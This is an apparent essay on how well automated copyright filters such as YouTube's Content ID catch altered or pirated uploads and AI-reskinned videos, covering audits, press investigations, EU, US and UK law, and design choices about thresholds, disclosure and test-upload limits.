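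For *We learn through mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed social media creators about copyright moderation. Most said they censored themselves, avoided some material or adjusted their work before posting. Dispute figures do not include videos that creators decided not to make.

### An audit with private uploads

Outsiders can test a filter without relying on claims and disputes by uploading videos whose copyright status they know. *Out of Tune*, a conference abstract by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, describes testing Content ID this way with several thousand videos in private mode. Content ID wrongly flagged videos at a rate of 45% and missed videos it should have flagged at the same rate.

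These rates are not comparable to the 0.51% dispute rate, because the audit counts errors among videos the researchers chose, while YouTube counts disputes among claims on everything its users upload. The abstract also does not describe how the researchers chose their videos, so multiplying 45% by YouTube's billions of claims would produce a meaningless number.

Bechtold and colleagues call the matching technology advanced and attribute the errors mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. They blame the wrong flags on copyright trolls, people who claim works they have no right to. On missed matches, they note that the major record labels use the system more effectively than independent ones. Even a perfect fingerprint finds no match if nobody has supplied a reference file for the song. The abstract mentions no deliberately altered copies, so its 45% miss rate is evidence about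 gaps in the reference collection but not much evidence about evasion.

### Full-length films on YouTube

*YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood's summer blockbusters* (Grant and Mickle, July 2025), published in *The New York Times*, describes an investigation by Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising campaigns. Clients of its founder, Krzysztof Franaszek, had noticed that up to 60% of their YouTube spending went to videos or channels labelled "no longer available". He wanted to know what they had paid for, and was not looking for pirated films at first. Adalytics' *Is YouTube billing* still treats the matter largely as a question of refunds for advertisers.

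Franaszek collected about 9,000 possible copyright violations, including films still in cinemas, Netflix exclusives and live college football. Together they had more than 250 million views. A copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* drew more than 200,000 viewers in the days after the film opened. *Times* reporters reviewed more than 100 of the uploads, and screen recordings showed YouTube recommending pirated films on its homepage.

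YouTube replied that Adalytics had ignored the rights holders' decisions. Its spokesman, Jack Malon, said rights holders had allowed about 90% of the videos flagged in 2024 to stay up, and suggested that Adalytics was trying to win customers. YouTube asked for examples and received 200 videos, most of them full-length films, but declined to say how many the rights holders had permitted. It closed the channels that had uploaded *Lilo & Stitch* and a Captain America film, because they had broken its spam rules. Malon also said YouTube does not track how many of the videos it removes for rights holders are recent full-length films.

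Disney is very unlikely to have approved a free copy of a film in its opening week, but the studios did not answer the newspaper's questions, so we don't know how many of the 9,000 uploads Content ID missed. We also can't calculate a miss rate from the 9,000, because Franaszek found the videos through advertising records and recommendations, not by sampling YouTube at random.

### Why the films got through

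A longer reprint of the same story, the Oman Observer's *YouTube pirates cashing in on Hollywood's Blockbusters*, reports that some pirates mirrored or cropped the picture, and others added clips of ordinary people after the film. Some deleted the video on the day they uploaded it, after it had gathered viewers.

According to *Why Advertisers Can't Figure Out If They're Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube*, in the trade publication AdExchanger, some accounts replaced a film within days with something harmless, such as a long recording of a video game. Some live sports streams zoomed, blurred or changed colour every few minutes, apparently to avoid detection.

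In one experiment described in the article, an advertising buyer downloaded a pirated film that had stayed on YouTube for days and uploaded it again from a test account. Content ID immediately flagged it as Viacom's property. If altered footage had hidden the film from Content ID, the second upload should have escaped too. The reference file may have arrived between the two uploads. The buyer wondered whether the rules differ by country, since many of the accounts seemed to be run from India, Pakistan or Vietnam. Copyright owners can choose different outcomes for different countries. One file cannot establish why the first upload survived, but it does show that a pirated film's survival is not by itself evidence of successful evasion.

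### Crude edits and calculated ones

The alterations YouTube reports seeing include changes to the pitch of the sound and to the colour, orientation or surroundings of the picture. Anyone with ordinary editing software can make these changes without knowing how a fingerprint works. Re-encoding on upload will not remove them because they alter the whole picture or soundtrack. In laboratory tests, even modest geometric edits have defeated several open video hashes.

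The optimised attacks in the research literature need a model to calculate against. A brief search found no documented case of anyone outside research using calculated noise or single inserted frames to get a video past a platform's filter. The clips that pirates added after films come closest to the insertion attacks, but nobody has reported whether they affected Content ID.

The account of the recirculated 2019 Christchurch footage does not fill this gap, because it concerns cryptographic hashes and does not show whether anyone deliberately evaded a perceptual hash.

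There are two possible explanations for the lack of documented optimised attacks. Pirates who can get 200,000 views from a film before it comes down have little reason to learn how to attack a neural network. Such an attack would also be hard to spot from outside, because a film with faint noise, unlike a mirrored one, looks to viewers like any other copy the filter missed. Only the platform could examine the file, and YouTube publishes examples of edits without saying how often it finds them.

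The known cases suggest two priorities for a platform with limited money. One is tolerating cropping and mirroring, which pirates are using now. The other is checking popular new uploads again within hours, since a robust filter is of no use if it finds a match after the uploader has deleted the video. Adversarial training would not help with cropping and mirroring or with late matches.

### Videos with a new performer

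AI tools now allow a kind of copying that fits neither group. In November 2026 the BBC reported on "reskinning", in which someone downloads a creator's video, uses AI to replace the person in it and posts the result. The British guitarist Sophie Lloyd found several accounts doing this with her performances. At least three videos on the Facebook page of a guitarist called "Mila Vasari" reproduced Lloyd's music, movements and facial expressions, according to The Beijing News' *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's findings. There is no sign that Vasari exists, and in the videos her fingers bend strangely and her guitar strings stay still when she strums.

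Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian dancer, learned from his followers that someone had used AI to turn him into a rabbit in a video that drew millions of views, more than his own. The account sold classes on making money from AI content, according to LaCapria's *AI guitarist gets thousands of views by copying UK musician's music*. BBC reporters found three accounts that used copies of guitarists' performances to promote or sell adult content. Guitar World's *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements* had described the same practice in June, citing a copy of a video by the guitarist Sophie Burrell that TikTok recommended to her.

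None of these reports tested whether replacing the performer hides the copy from a filter. If a reskinned guitar video keeps the original recording, an audio fingerprint should still match it. The room and the camera angle also stay the same, so a perceptual hash might match too, although nobody appears to have published a test.

Boing Boing's *TikTok flooded with deepfake copies of real creators' videos* (2025) describes a copy that would be much harder to match. A TikTok account posted a video in which an AI-generated speaker with an AI-generated voice repeated word for word what another user had said a few days earlier. The video received more than 200,000 views. Because neither the sound nor the picture needs to resemble the original, a platform would have to compare transcripts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says the company is working on ways to catch copies that keep a script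 or joke but replace the visuals.

A second obstacle, separate from robustness, is that no platform's system can recognise a reskinned video as a copy without a stored copy of the original to compare it with. Only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID in 2025, though YouTube offers smaller creators a separate Copyright Match Tool. TikTok says it has labelled more than a billion videos as AI-generated, but these labels do not identify the works behind the videos.

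Makers of such figures have mixed motives. Sarah Armstrong-Smith, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (2026), thinks they keep enough of a real person to be convincing and change enough to avoid claims of copyright infringement or identity theft. Tina Kendall, who studies online culture at Anglia Ruskin University, describes accounts that look for already popular videos and copy them cheaply to attract an audience. A new face also helps attract an audience, because the account can reuse the same invented character in hundreds of videos. According to Louder's *Guitar hero Sophie Lloyd on AI fakes*, the British performers' union Equity considers current copyright law inadequate and wants new protection.

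### What European law asks

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms directly liable when users upload protected works without permission. A platform can avoid liability if, among other things, it works to keep out material that rights holders have identified. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) explains that this condition in effect requires platforms to check uploads before publication, and that large platforms need automatic tools to do so. According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the Court saw no valid alternative to such tools at the time.

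Poland had asked the Court to annul these provisions as a breach of freedom of expression. The Court refused, but held that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads, and so could block lawful ones, is incompatible with that freedom. Platforms also do not have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to find it unlawful. A parody is an example, since it may contain the same frames as an infringing copy. EFF observed that the Court recognised the conflict with free expression but did not ban filters.

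The European Commission's guidance of June 2021 comes closest to dealing with altered copies. *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (elawnora, 2021) reports that it recommends platforms limit automatic blocking before publication to "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as exact or merely technically altered copies of entire works. A complete film that someone has mirrored, recoloured or covered with faint noise would presumably qualify, whatever the reason for the change. A 30-second excerpt in a film review would not, even if copied exactly. A reskinned video is harder to classify, because replacing the performer is more than a technical alteration.

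The guidance is a weak rule for engineers. It is not legally binding, and the Commission said it might need revising after the Court's ruling, which came ten months later. IRIS Merlin's *European Commission*, a legal news report, reports that a platform can be liable if it disregards information about content that rights holders have specially "earmarked", even when an upload is not manifestly infringing. Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 Guidance* criticises this as a retreat. The Commission had told the Court that Article 17 respects fundamental rights only if blocking is limited to manifestly infringing content.

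Article 17 of the directive is more specific about wrongful blocks. It requires platforms to handle complaints without undue delay and to have a person review decisions to block or remove an upload. Users must also have access to out-of-court settlement and to the courts. Human review should correct a forced match, but only after the block and only if the user complains.

### American and British law

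Under Section 512 of the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform is not liable for infringing uploads if it meets certain conditions, chiefly removing them promptly when a rights holder sends a valid notice. The platform does not have to search for copies to qualify. Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 over clips that users had uploaded without permission, and YouTube won by relying on the act. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Times* that the law moved the burden of protecting copyright from platforms to rights holders.

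Section 512 therefore does not require Content ID, and it does not say how well a filter should resist altered copies. A mirrored film still infringes copyright, and the rights holder can send a notice against it as against any other copy, but has to find it first. Someone whose video is removed after a notice can send a counter-notification. YouTube says the claimant then has ten business days to show evidence of court action, or the video is restored. Most Content ID claims never reach this stage. In 2025, 10,698 claims did, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit.

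The duties in the British Online Safety Act 2023 cover illegal content such as child sexual abuse material and terrorism, but not copyright infringement. In its codes of practice under the act, the communications regulator Ofcom recommends that certain services use hash matching to detect known child abuse images and videos. A platform that follows the codes counts as meeting the corresponding duty. Draft amendments would extend hash matching to intimate images shared without consent.

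Perceptual hash matching can find some altered copies, but the cryptographic matching that the draft amendments accept as a fallback for video cannot. The act requires platforms to have regard to freedom of expression and to let users complain about takedowns of their content.

| Law | Must the platform search uploads? | Deliberately altered copies | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 17 | In effect yes, for works that rights holders have identified | Guidance accepts automatic blocking of technically altered copies of whole works | Filters must not block lawful uploads, and a person must review complaints |
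| US, section 512 | No | The rights holder has to find the copy and send a notice | Counter-notification, then return of the video unless the claimant goes to court |
| UK, Online Safety Act codes | Recommended for certain services and known illegal material | Perceptual matching finds some, cryptographic matching none | Complaints procedure |

None of the three laws sets a minimum share of altered copies that a filter must find or a maximum rate of false matches, so platforms have to choose both through their thresholds.

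### Where to set the threshold

At YouTube's volume, even a slightly looser threshold could produce many wrong claims. A 1% increase in its 2.5 billion yearly claims would add 25 million. If half of those were wrong, the extra errors would nearly equal the 12.8 million disputes that uploaders filed in 2025. The company says that its matching must adapt to transformed copies but cannot "extrapolate so far" that it also matches works that are only similar.

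In the EU, a platform may be liable for the copies its filter lets through, and it must not block lawful uploads. In the US, Section 512 puts less legal pressure on platforms, because a platform that responds properly to notices keeps its protection from liability even if its filter misses a film.

An operator could use different thresholds for different purposes, blocking a video automatically only when it is very confident of a match and sending weaker matches to a person. The staff time needed for review limits this approach. If staff spent two minutes on each of 25 million claims a year, the work would take about 830,000 hours, or some 460 full-time employees. That is feasible for a company of Google's size but not for a small video host.

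An operator could also vary the threshold with the length of the match. At one frame a second, a two-hour film has 7,200 sampled frames. A rule that required only 720 of them to match in the right order would still detect the film if alterations hid nine frames in ten, and unrelated videos would rarely reach that number by chance. For short excerpts, the operator could keep a strict threshold or leave the decision to a person. This approach would fit the Commission's guidance, which reserves automatic blocking for matches of entire works. It would not help the owner of a 20-second clip, and reskinned videos are usually short.

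Missed copies and false matches are both much more serious for child sexual abuse material. A missed copy lets evidence of a crime against a child keep circulating, and a false match may lead to a police report about an innocent person. A platform can justify a looser threshold for this material if a trained reviewer checks each uncertain match before anyone reports it.

### What to disclose

Publishing a filter's design helps attackers, who do far better in white-box tests than in black-box ones. Keeping the design secret does not prevent every attack, though, since researchers got altered songs past Content ID without seeing its code.

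Secrecy also makes independent scrutiny difficult. AdExchanger reports that a large part of an advertiser's spending on YouTube often appears in a category that names no videos. One buyer ran test advertisements on about 40 of the suspected pirate uploads. Within a day, the report showed where the advertisements had run, but after a few days most of the videos had moved into the unnamed category. Outsiders therefore have little time to collect evidence of how much pirated film Content ID misses.

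A platform could publish its filter's results without revealing its mechanism. It could register a set of works, have an outside tester alter them in ways the engineers do not know in advance, and publish the share of altered copies the filter detects. The alterations should include faint calculated noise as well as crops and mirrored pictures, because success against one kind is weak evidence of success against the other. A similar test on lawful videos would measure how often the filter wrongly blocks them. Neither figure would reveal which frames the system samples or where its threshold lies, and both would provide information that claims and disputes cannot.

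### How many test uploads to allow

YouTube checks a video during upload and warns the uploader before publication if it contains material that may lead to a Content ID claim. The uploader can then edit out the material or dispute the claim. This helps people who did not know that a café's background music was protected, and it gives licence holders time to resolve a claim before the video is published.

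The same answer helps an evader, who can learn whether an altered film would pass before publishing it. Because black-box attacks often need thousands of queries per video, a platform can gain some protection by limiting how often a user may test similar videos and by reporting only whether a claim applies, not a score. Neither measure stops someone whose single crude edit happens to work, and people with many accounts can get around the limit on tests.

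Tight limits would also stop audits. Bechtold and colleagues needed several thousand private uploads to measure errors that do not appear in YouTube's own figures. A platform could give vetted researchers a separate allowance if they agree to report weaknesses privately before publishing. Filters for illegal material need even stricter rules, because a public checking tool would let offenders find out which files a platform already recognises. Only the platform, the regulator and organisations legally allowed to handle such material should test these filters.
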